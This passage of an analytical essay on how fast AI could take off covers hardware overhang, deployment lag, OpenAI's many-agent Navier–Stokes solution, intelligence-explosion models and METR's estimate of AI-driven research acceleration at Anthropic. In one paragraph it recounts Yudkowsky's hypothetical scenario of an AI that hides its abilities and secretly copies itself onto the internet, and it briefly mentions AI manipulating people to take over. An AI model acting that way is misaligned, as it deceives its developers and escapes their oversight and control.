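Recent model releases fit this reply. Claude Opus 4.6 could complete much longer tasks than Opus 4.5, and that improvement is the same whether Anthropic runs one copy of each or a million. Copying would add to the improvement if a new model also needed much less compute to run, because the same hardware could then support more copies. But if the first human-level AI has to reason at great length to reach that level, there may be fewer copies of it than of its predecessor.

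AI Impacts considered "train versus test" a variant of the same argument and similarly weak. It was less sure about this one because it thought it might not have understood a stronger form that other people find compelling.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) supports part of the order the argument assumes, since most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Running one copy takes little computing power compared with training, but OpenAI serves about a billion people, and in 2025 it used roughly as much computing power to run its models as for all its research and training.

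If OpenAI had stopped all research and used its research hardware to run models, it could have run about twice as many copies. Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing power quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, so a doubling equals about six months of growth. The hardware freed when training ends is far more than one copy needs, but it isn't enormous compared with the hardware that already runs older models.

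Christiano similarly replied that if someone can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising $5 billion to train one that would only transform it, because the investors would have had six months of enormous profits.

Yudkowsky answered that natural selection could produce *Homo erectus*, a slightly worse human, before it could produce a human. He thought Christiano's claim assumed that AI would not improve itself or cross any threshold of ability, and that its developers could control it. He accepted that someone might make good money from a superhuman translation program for six months, but did not think this would change the final outcome. He objects to the claim that the previous system would be nearly as good. If it isn't, the jump comes from the new system's abilities, and copying makes the jump larger.

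### Hardware overhang

Copying matters most when a new method is much better than the one it replaces and plenty of hardware is ready to run it. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) notes that having so much hardware available might amplify the impact of the first human-level AI.

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined a common forecast that cheap hardware would lead to human-level AI within a few decades. Sandberg summarised their reply in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). What happens when human-level AI arrives depends on which ingredient was missing:

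- If hardware was the obstacle, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its developers can afford. They will have little left for extra copies, and growth will be limited by how fast they can get more hardware.
- If software was the obstacle, hardware will have kept improving after it became good enough. Once someone finds the right software, developers can immediately run many copies, or faster and larger versions.

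Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every two years, and the software for human-level AI arrives 20 years after a project could first have afforded the hardware to run one copy. The same budget would then pay for about 1,000 copies. Sandberg concluded that human-level AI would arrive fairly gently if it came early and very sharply if it came late, and that it was hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth arrival.

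He leaned towards thinking that software was the obstacle to AI. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not improved as radically. He suggested that new ideas and experiments have to come one after another, so 10,000 researchers working for a year probably could not beat 1,000 working for ten. He thought it would be dangerous if AI arrived late and suddenly, because this would leave little time to make it safe and would reward whoever moved first. One remedy was to slow the improvement of hardware, but he doubted that anyone would want to.

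In the hardware overhang argument, human-level AI is something that developers either have or do not have. But since 2010 developers have built many weaker systems, which now occupy hardware that would otherwise be idle. This makes an overhang less likely if the new system is a slightly better language model, but not if it uses a radically more efficient method.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. If Byrnes is right that a single gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI, and an H100 is at least as capable as that card, existing hardware could run about 20 million copies. They would replace language models that were much less capable and needed more hardware, so both the number of copies and the output of each would rise. If each copy produced 10 times as much as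 its predecessor and needed a hundredth of the hardware, the same machines would produce 1,000 times as much. However, no company controls all of this hardware. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

Lukas Gloor, the LessWrong contributor who compared culture to a hardware overhang, extended the idea to the tools an AI could use. Even with suitable ways of acting on the world, an AI would have struggled to take over in the Stone Age, because its tools, including the people it might manipulate, would not have been very useful or reliable. An AI in 1995 would have had better tools, but the internet was new and many ways of gaining knowledge or power did not exist yet. Gloor thought it was arguably easier than ever for an AI to transform the world quickly and more or less alone.

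This kind of overhang grows even if AI does not improve, since every new online service or automated factory is something a future AI could use. But today's models already search the internet and run programs, so AI Impacts' reply applies here too. These tools would cause a sudden change only if a new system were much better at using them than the last one.

### Deployment lag

Copying a program takes minutes, but businesses may need years to make use of it. Fast-takeoff proponents can argue that this delay could make later change more abrupt. If today's AI takes years to deploy and a very powerful AI takes days, the powerful one could arrive before the world has made full use of earlier systems.

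Christiano replied that between AI that is slow to deploy and AI that is fast to deploy, there will be AI that takes an intermediate time. This is plausible, but whether it keeps the impact gradual depends on how quickly the delay shrinks:

date of impact = date of invention + delay

Suppose developers finish a better system every year from 2027 to 2030. Christiano's intermediate systems then exist, however long the delay before each one takes effect. If the delays are 6, 5.5, 5 and 4.5 years, the systems take effect at six-month intervals from 2033, so change comes twice as fast as invention but is still gradual. If the delays are 6, 5, 4 and 3 years, all four systems take effect in 2033. The AISafety.com Reading Group called this the "sonic boom" argument, because an aircraft flying at the speed of sound keeps pace with its own noise, which then arrives all at once.

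The group added that a company might keep a system secret and wait to deploy it, because deployment would show rivals what is possible.

Yudkowsky thought most of the delay came from regulation, slow adoption and bureaucracy. He expected these to hold AI back until it could act without permission, so the delay would stay long and then vanish. In the example, the delays might be 6, 6, 6 and 0 years, so the 2030 system would take effect three years before the 2027 one.

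Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* distinguishes how quickly AI's capabilities improve from how quickly its impact on a particular area grows, which depends much more on decisions about deployment. A company can make those decisions in an afternoon when the area is its own research.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem shows how short the delay can be. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had been training a new model since 28 August and had not released it to the public. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, it set copies of the unfinished model to work on all the open ones. The copies had the Navier–Stokes solution on 5 September, after 88 hours.

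The copies worked in groups whose members could message each other. Some groups tried to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result and passed useful ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents.

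Multiplying 10,000 agents by 88 hours overstates the work, because many agents joined late. Tokens are a better measure. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem, or between 65 and 2,200 years of human work at Epoch AI's conversion rates. This was a small part of what OpenAI could run. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025, or 130 billion about every ten minutes. The new model probably cost more per token. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, which works out to over ten times GPT-5's price per token. Even so, $15 million would buy only about two hours of GPT-5's total output at GPT-5's price.

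OpenAI had therefore been able to run 10,000 copies of earlier models for some time, so the number of copies was not new. The company credited a "step change" in the model's performance, and during the run it replaced the agents' model with a further-trained version. The Euler result also suggests that the model's quality made the difference, since it took only about a hundredth as many agents.

People contributed too. According to Live Science, the general approach of applying a smooth outside force to the fluid came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI's staff chose which problem to focus on and guided the agents' exchange of ideas.

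The copies mainly added speed and variety. If 100 agents could have done the work of the 10,000 at a hundredth of the speed, they would have needed about a year. Sandberg's point about research suggests a smaller slowdown, because extra agents cannot shorten steps that have to wait for others.

Numbers and quality can also reinforce each other. If each of *n* independent attempts has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

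1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose a new model raises *p*, the chance that a single attempt solves a problem, from one in a million to one in a thousand. One attempt is still very unlikely to succeed, but with 1,000 attempts the chance of a solution rises from 0.1% to 63%. The improvement came from the new model, but it might have gone unnoticed without the many copies that turned it into a famous result.

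Running many copies works especially well in mathematics because one correct proof is enough and a computer can check it. GPT-6 Astra, an older model, took 17 hours to put the Navier–Stokes proof into a form that the proof-checking program Lean could verify. If 10,000 agents each proposed a business strategy, somebody would still have to work out which one was good. The clearest way to separate the effect of the model's quality from that of the number of copies would be to give 10,000 copies of GPT-6 Astra the same problem, hints and time, but OpenAI reported no such comparison.

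## AI that improves AI

OpenAI's 10,000 agents worked on a problem in mathematics, but a company can also set its models to work on AI research. A better model then does better research, which leads to a better model still. This loop is the subject of the *intelligence explosion* argument, which the mathematician I. J. Good set out in 1965:

1. An "ultraintelligent" machine could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
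2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Such a machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, quote Good's prediction that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

These steps don't establish how far or how fast the machines would improve. If successive machines scored 100, 150, 175 and 187.5 on some test, with each gain half the last, every machine would be better than its designer but none would reach 200.

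Yudkowsky tried to fill this gap in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked how much an AI gains when it uses its thinking to get better algorithms, faster chips or more chips. Growth accelerates if each round of improvement makes the next one larger and dies away if each makes the next one smaller. He thought human evolution set a lower limit on these returns, because small changes to the brain had brought large gains. He also told Christiano that people have no experience of this kind of self-improvement (Yudkowsky and Christiano), since nobody can read their own source code or copy themselves to test a change.

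### A fast loop is not a jump

AI Impacts notes that each step in an intelligence explosion would be only a little faster than the last, so the explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity. But if progress sped up enough in a short time, it would look much like one.

Suppose developers take 12 months to build a new model, and each model after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The twentieth model then takes about seven weeks, and the total time never exceeds ten years, however many models they build. The first 22 models take about nine years, and all the rest arrive in the tenth. If the company releases one model a year, the public sees an enormous jump at the end, even though the company's own records show a smooth curve.

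AI Impacts replied to the argument that feedback loops are common but very rarely go fast enough and far enough to dominate the world. Bacteria multiply until they run out of food, for example, and engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades without any one company leaving the rest of the economy behind. A possible loop is therefore weak evidence of an explosion. The group knew of no strong reason to think that this loop would be exceptional, though it suspected that somebody had offered one. It said the argument could be strong if either of these turned up:

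- a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent feedback loop
- quantitative models of how the parts of the loop currently affect one another that suggest very fast growth in intelligence

In their 2008 debate, Yudkowsky and Hanson discussed a historical test case, Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. He hoped that better computer tools would help engineers build even better ones, and so on. His team's tools were useful but did not put the team far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky called the project "insufficiently recursive", because a mouse speeds up only a small part of an engineer's work and does not improve the engineer's brain. An AI that does all of AI research would not have this limitation, so Engelbart's experience is a better guide to AI that assists researchers than to AI that replaces them.

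### When progress accelerates and when it fades

Eth and Davidson reduce the question to one number, *r*, which is how many times software quality doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. They count software as twice as good if it raises AI's research output by as much as running twice as many copies would. If *S* is the quality of software and *R* is the total research so far, then:

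*S* is proportional to *R*^*r*

Doubling *S* means multiplying *R* by 2^(1/*r*), so the work needed for each doubling grows by that factor too. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Each doubling in software quality then also doubles the amount of research done per month. The time for each doubling, compared with the one before, is therefore:

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

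If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, so progress accelerates. If *r* is exactly 1, software keeps doubling at a steady pace, and if it is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress fades.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, progress slows, because two AIs need three months to write the next six papers and four AIs then need four and a half months to write 18. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the two AIs write the next three papers in a month and a half, and the doubling after that takes just over a month. In theory, infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months.

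The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes one month:

| | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.4 | *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 41 days | 30 days | 25 days | 19 days |
| Third doubling | 55 days | 30 days | 20 days | 12 days |
| Fifth doubling | 100 days | 30 days | 14 days | 5 days |
| Total time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 4.5 years | 10 months | 146 days | 81 days |

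A feedback loop that fades can still produce fast progress at first. At *r* = 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in the first ten months, which Eth and Davidson think is roughly comparable to a year of recent AI progress from all sources, including new hardware. But this progress would start from AI that could already do all AI research.

At *r* = 3, the formula gives infinite progress after 82 days. That can't happen, because there is a limit to how good an algorithm can be on a fixed set of chips, and *r* must fall to zero as software approaches that limit. Eth and Davidson also suggest that people might keep progress fairly steady by tightening rules when it seems too fast and relaxing them when it seems too slow, much as many governments tightened and relaxed COVID lockdowns.

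Their formula assumes that ten AIs working for a month achieve as much as one working for ten months. If extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work, the values in every column of the table move closer to those for *r* = 1.

### Neutrons and research cycles

Christiano replied that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that even simple, continuous feedback loops do not change so gradually. His example was a nuclear reactor, where neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. The *multiplication factor* is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next cycle. Yudkowsky pointed out that a reactor with a factor of 0.999 behaves very differently from one with a factor of 1.001.

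If a reactor starts with one neutron, the average number after 1,000 cycles is:

- 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37
- 1.001^1000 ≈ 2.7

Yudkowsky is right about the long run. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, the chain dies out after about 1,000 neutrons in total, while at 1.001 it keeps growing. But after 1,000 cycles the second reaction is only about seven times as large as the first, so how sudden the change is depends on how long a cycle takes. A thousand cycles take a tenth of a second if each lasts a ten-thousandth of a second, almost three years if each is a day of AI research, and 83 years if each is a month-long project.

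A higher factor would make the change faster. If each month of research made AI 1.5 times as good at research, AI would be about 130 times as good after a year. The comparison with neutrons shows that it matters when the factor crosses 1, but it gives no reason to expect that to happen quickly or each cycle of improvement to be short.

Yudkowsky tried to estimate the timing from human history. People took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own ways of thinking to being barely able to build AI. He called that an eyeblink in evolutionary time, and concluded that AI might go from mediocre to great at self-improvement in a month, or even an hour. The month can be reconstructed by applying the same proportion to AI's history. If our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees six million years ago, 10,000 years is 1/600 of the time since, and 1/600 of AI's 75-year history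 is about six weeks. But AI research need not follow the same proportions as evolution.

In another exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano proposed measuring how well AI can make further AI progress without human help. He expected AI to get continuously better at this task, as at others. When AI takes over from human researchers, it should therefore be improving itself about as fast as they had been. If it were much slower, people would still be doing most of the research, and if it were much faster, it would have taken over earlier.

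Suppose people alone would double the quality of AI in a year. An AI that would need ten years to do the same adds little. Once an AI could do it in one year, people and AI together would take about six months. Progress would then be about twice as fast as with people alone, which people would notice but could probably keep up with.

Later progress depends on *r*. If the first doubling takes six months, the formula gives infinite progress after about 16 months when *r* is 3, and after almost three years when *r* is 1.4. Christiano's argument therefore limits the speed of an explosion only at the start.

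Human involvement also weakens the comparison with a reactor. Nothing outside a pile of uranium sustains its reaction, so little happens until its multiplication factor passes 1. People have kept AI research growing for decades, so an AI that could not sustain progress on its own can still speed it up.

Yudkowsky described a possible scenario in which the change is more abrupt. A company uses an AI to help with a dozen internal experiments, then sets its successor to work on improving itself. Excited by the results, the company gives the successor ten times as much computing power. The AI becomes much more general, works out that it should hide its abilities, and builds a secret copy of itself elsewhere on the internet. Yudkowsky stressed that this was only one possibility. The scenario requires the AI's research ability to leap within a generation or two. A feedback loop can't explain a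 leap that happens before the loop has had time to run, so something else would have to cause it, such as finding a missing algorithm.

### Estimates of *r*

Because *r* also applies to research by people, economists can estimate it before AI takes over the research. They compare how fast software improves with how fast the total amount of research grows. For example, Epoch AI found that the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If total research doubled every 12.6 months, *r* would be 1.4.

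Eth and Davidson collected estimates for several fields. The last one is their own and the others are Epoch AI's:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for allocating resources) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (how much data it needs) | 1.6 |
| Solving puzzles made of true-or-false statements | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

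Image recognition is the closest of these to modern AI, but its plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4 includes both fading and accelerating progress. Epoch AI estimated the number of researchers by counting people who published papers, which doesn't account for how good they are or how long they spend on research.

Eth and Davidson raise the estimates for two reasons. Developers also improve a model after its main training, which might double *r*. The figures also leave out many gains in what AI can do, as opposed to how efficiently it does it, and including these might double *r* again. Eth and Davidson's best guess is that *r* is currently between about 1 and 4. The adjustments are large compared with the evidence behind them. Without them, the estimate for chess is below the threshold and the estimate for linear programming is barely above it.

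They also consider how much more efficient training could become. By common estimates, the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, or around 10^24 by the age of 30. Grok 4's training used about 500 times as many. If training could become as efficient as human learning, software could double in efficiency about nine times before it matched the brain. An explosion with *r* well above 1 could achieve those doublings in a few months.

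However, training a new model can take months. At *r* = 3, all ten doublings in the earlier table happen in less time than a three-month training run. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run, or improve models without retraining them from scratch. Eth and Davidson think such methods might allow an explosion, but accept that training time would slow it down.

### Thorstad's objections

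The philosopher David Thorstad argues against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He thinks the claim that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate to far beyond the human level is extraordinary, and that its supporters have not given enough evidence for it. He also gives several reasons to expect growth to slow.

One objection is that good ideas get harder to find, but *r* already takes this into account and can stay far above 1 even as research becomes much harder. Over four decades from the early 1970s, the number of researchers needed to keep up Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of transistors on a chip, grew about 18-fold. That is just over four doublings of research effort, while the number of transistors doubled about 20 times, so each doubling of effort yielded roughly five doublings of the result. Eth and Davidson cite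 estimates of *r* of 5 to 7 for hardware, though they think these may be somewhat too high.

Thorstad also notes that growth eventually runs into physical limits. Everyone in the debate agrees, but this matters only if the limits are close. Human learning is more efficient than AI training, which suggests that the limits are not close, at least if engineers can find methods as good as the brain's.

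A harder objection is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the things that produce it. Computing power has increased exponentially, while performance in chess and several other fields has risen at a roughly steady pace. Suppose intelligence rises by only one point each time software quality doubles. If *r* is 3, AI gains one point in the first month and nine more in the next 51 days, so growth still accelerates. If *r* is 0.7, the fifth point takes more than three times as long as the first, so Thorstad is right.

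His objection therefore doesn't rule out an explosion, but it shows that a vast increase in software quality may amount to a smaller increase in intelligence. His demand for evidence is more convincing, because each estimate of *r* describes a period when people did the research and had more computing power every year. A software-only explosion would have to continue without growth in computing power.

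### Whether computing power holds research back

Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can stop growth even if everything else improves. The most likely bottleneck in AI research is computing power, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Better researchers can learn more from each experiment by planning it more carefully, but only up to a limit. After that, progress slows because later discoveries take more experiments than earlier ones.

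Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts numbers on this using σ, the elasticity of substitution, here between thinking and chips. If the two are equally important at the start, the maximum speed-up from unlimited thinking on fixed hardware is:

2^(σ/(1 − σ))

This is Jones and Tonetti's weak-links formula with half the work automated.

| σ | Fastest possible progress, compared with today |
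|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | About 4 times |
| 0.71 | About 6 times |
| 0.83 | About 30 times |
| 0.87 | About 100 times |
| 1 | No limit |

Economists' estimates for other industries mostly give limits between 2 and 100. Epoch AI used a figure of 0.7 from American manufacturing to argue that a software-driven explosion would fade before efficiency improved tenfold.

Forethought, a research organisation, gives several reasons to think chips are less of a bottleneck in AI research:

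- Economists usually study cases where the ratio of workers to machines changes by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change the ratio of thinking to chips by many factors of ten.
- Their estimates are for more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. In one survey, eight AI researchers were asked how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as the best one, and their median guess was six times.
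- As algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments.
- AI might make progress by routes that need few large experiments, such as better instructions and tools for existing models.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs are informative, and that more efficient algorithms don't make more of these experiments possible because the biggest models keep growing. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen significantly in the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

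Forethought thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. How much the difference matters depends on how far the explosion has gone:

| Increase in research labour | Speed-up if σ = 0.83 | Speed-up if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 100,000 times | 20 times | 316 times |

In this range, a shortage of chips would hardly affect the start of an explosion but could stop it later. The calculation also assumes that thinking and chips are equally important now. Companies have been adding chips much faster than staff. If researchers have become the scarcer resource, the limits are higher than those in the first table.

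Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance of a software explosion, which it defines as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. A smaller or slower acceleration is more likely. In practice, companies will also keep buying chips.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ directly at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much the companies' computing power per employee rose as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If computing power and employees are easy to substitute for each other, companies should use much more computing power per employee when chips get cheaper.

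In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is above 1, an explosion only requires *r* to be above 1. If σ is below 1, progress explodes only if discoveries make further discoveries easier instead of harder. They find that implausible, since human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

They estimated σ at 2.58, which makes an explosion plausible. But when they counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of total computing power, the estimate was −0.10. σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, extra thinking is useless without more experiments.

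Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and no direct data on how much computing power went into research. They assumed that research always used a third as much as training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Their second model therefore holds the number of large experiments constant, whereas Forethought says it has fallen. They acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

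### Faster progress at Anthropic

By late 2026, researchers could also check directly whether AI was speeding up its own improvement. From August to October, METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

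The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of an index that Epoch AI uses to combine many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. One explanation is that the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the acceleration is not real. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other companies do.

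Progress can speed up without a feedback loop. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration it reported in April 2026 to reasoning models, which might bring only a temporary gain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change at Anthropic. METR tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

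Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind this. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic said it redacted information that could speed up other AI developers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the data on Anthropic's models look more like a continuous acceleration when unreleased models are included. Someone who saw only the public models could reasonably conclude that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace was otherwise unchanged, but that interpretation doesn't fit the full data.

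### How much faster the researchers are

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The calculation has three stages:

1. AI improves through better software and more computing power. If each had contributed half of the old pace and only software sped up, software must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. If software had contributed two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
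2. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and σ is 1, its speed grows with the square root of labour, so the speed-up in labour has to be between 4 and 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, keeping up the new pace might take a speed-up of about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to this estimate. But people may be poor judges of their own productivity, and σ might not be 1. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was as good as before, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with this analysis.

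METR's finding also bears on the dispute about chips. If AI has made software research 2.5 to 3 times as fast, the limit on the speedup must be higher than the 2 implied by a σ of 0.5. Extra thinking must also help even without more large experiments, contrary to what Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies. The limit could still be 6 or 30, so the evidence shows that an acceleration can begin but not how far it can go.

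In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company based this estimate on ratings by its own models. If that 26% took no time and AI gave no other help, researchers would be only 1.35 times as fast, according to the speed-up formula for partly automated work. A tenfold speed-up would therefore have to come mostly from AI's help with work that people still lead.

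Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees the risk of catastrophe from them was low. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

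Forecasters draw different conclusions from the acceleration. Cotra thinks that a simple extrapolation of it implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures, in which Claude leads most of the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

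Ege Erdil is more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. He also co-wrote the Epoch AI study behind most of the estimates of *r* in the earlier table, so a person can take those estimates seriously and still expect a long wait. But 20% is high for an event that AI Impacts, in 2018, thought it had no good reason to expect.

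### Whether AI Impacts would change its verdict

AI Impacts' first condition, a strong reason to expect a fast and lasting loop, is partly met. METR's assessment gives good reason to think that AI is already greatly speeding up AI research at one leading company. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But a year is a short period for a loop that would have to continue despite scarce chips, long training runs and harder research problems.

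The condition about quantitative models is closer to being met. Eth and Davidson's central estimates imply that progress would accelerate once AI does all AI research, and even in their fading case progress is fast. But the plausible range for *r* includes values below 1, and Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ support opposite conclusions. The models show that an explosion is plausible and which numbers determine whether it happens, but nobody has measured those numbers well enough to say that it is likely.

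The group's reply that it knew of no reason to treat this loop as exceptional is therefore out of date, but its remark that such a loop is not strictly a jump still holds. At 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic gets about 11 months further ahead of its previous trend each year, spread over many models. At that rate it would take about 11 years to get ten years ahead, or about three if the pace doubled again every year.

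The next few measurements should help tell these cases apart. If AI's help only makes up for harder research problems, Anthropic's pace should level off near twice the old one. If the loop is strong enough to overcome them, the pace should keep rising, to three or four times the old one and beyond, even if computing power grows no faster than before.
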